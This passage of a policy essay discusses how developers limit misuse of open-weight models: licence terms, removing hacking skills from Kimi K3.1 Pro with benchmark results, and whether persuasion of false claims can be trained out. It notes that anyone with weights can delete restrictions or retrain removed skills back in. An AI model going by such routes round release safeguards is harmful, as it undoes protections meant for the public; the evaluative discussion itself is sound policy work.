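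A licence can forbid certain uses of a released model without preventing them. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said this was unauthorised and violated its policy, but it could not disable their copy. A few days later, Meta made an exception to its ban on military uses for American defence agencies and contractors. No developer appears to have won a court case over a use restriction in this kind of licence, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights.

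Licences work better against companies that the developer can find. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, described in *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, requires a company that sells access to the model and earns over $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name prominently. These commercial terms don't limit what people may do with the model, but Moonshot has a realistic chance of enforcing them because a hosting company has a name, customers and a bank account.

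If a host thinks violating a model's licence carries a 10% risk of losing its $50 million business, the expected cost of a violation is $5 million. Someone who runs the model at home to write fake letters from voters risks almost nothing, because the letters don't reveal which model wrote them. A licence for an epistemic AI tool could therefore put most of the duties on hosts, such as investigating reports of impersonation and keeping records of business customers. Anonymous users who run the model themselves would be as free as before.

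### Removing a capability before release

A developer that can't control anonymous users can try to release a less dangerous model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had become better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to teach the model hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in the later stage where the model practises and earns rewards. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

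Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

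The effect on attackers is probably even smaller. Moonshot reports that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solves 85.7% of the tasks. An attacker who would have used the full version of Kimi can download DeepSeek's model instead and lose about five percentage points rather than 9.5. Someone with enough computing power could also use public security material to train the missing skill back into Kimi.

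The ability to persuade would be harder to remove from a reasoning tool than security skills, because security exercises form a fairly distinct body of data, while people try to persuade one another in almost every kind of writing. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most effective strategy was to give people facts and evidence, which good explanations also do. Training a model to offer fewer relevant facts would therefore make it worse at explaining as well as persuading. A developer could more safely remove the ability to imitate particular people's voices, but this would hardly weaken a model that persuades with plenty of facts.

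Forecasting similarly depends on strategic analysis. To estimate whether an official will prosecute a rival, a model has to consider what the official would gain, how the courts might rule and how the rival might respond. The official would need to consider the same things to plan the prosecution. A model that couldn't do this analysis would be less useful to the official, but it would also give voters a worse forecast.

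Leaving out the parts that turn analysis into action for a client is more practical. A developer can avoid rewarding the model for changing people's minds, and release it without databases of individuals or software that tests messages on simulated voters. A competent campaign could rebuild some of what was left out, but casual users mostly wouldn't.

The test of an accuracy instruction by Costello and colleagues suggests that a model's ability to persuade people of false things may also be partly separable from its ability to persuade them of true ones. Anyone with the weights could delete such an instruction, so the developer would have to train the restriction into the model. It is an open question whether the restriction would survive retraining by a determined user.

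A developer could find out by copying Moonshot's comparison. It would train one version with the restriction and one without, then measure how well each promotes false claims, defends true ones, forecasts events and helps readers answer questions about a report. If the restricted version is 40% worse at promoting false claims and 2% worse at everything else, the restriction is probably worth having. If every score falls by a similar amount, the restriction has only made the tool worse. The developer should then spend $1,000 retraining the restricted version, as a persuader might, and measure how much of the lost ability comes back.
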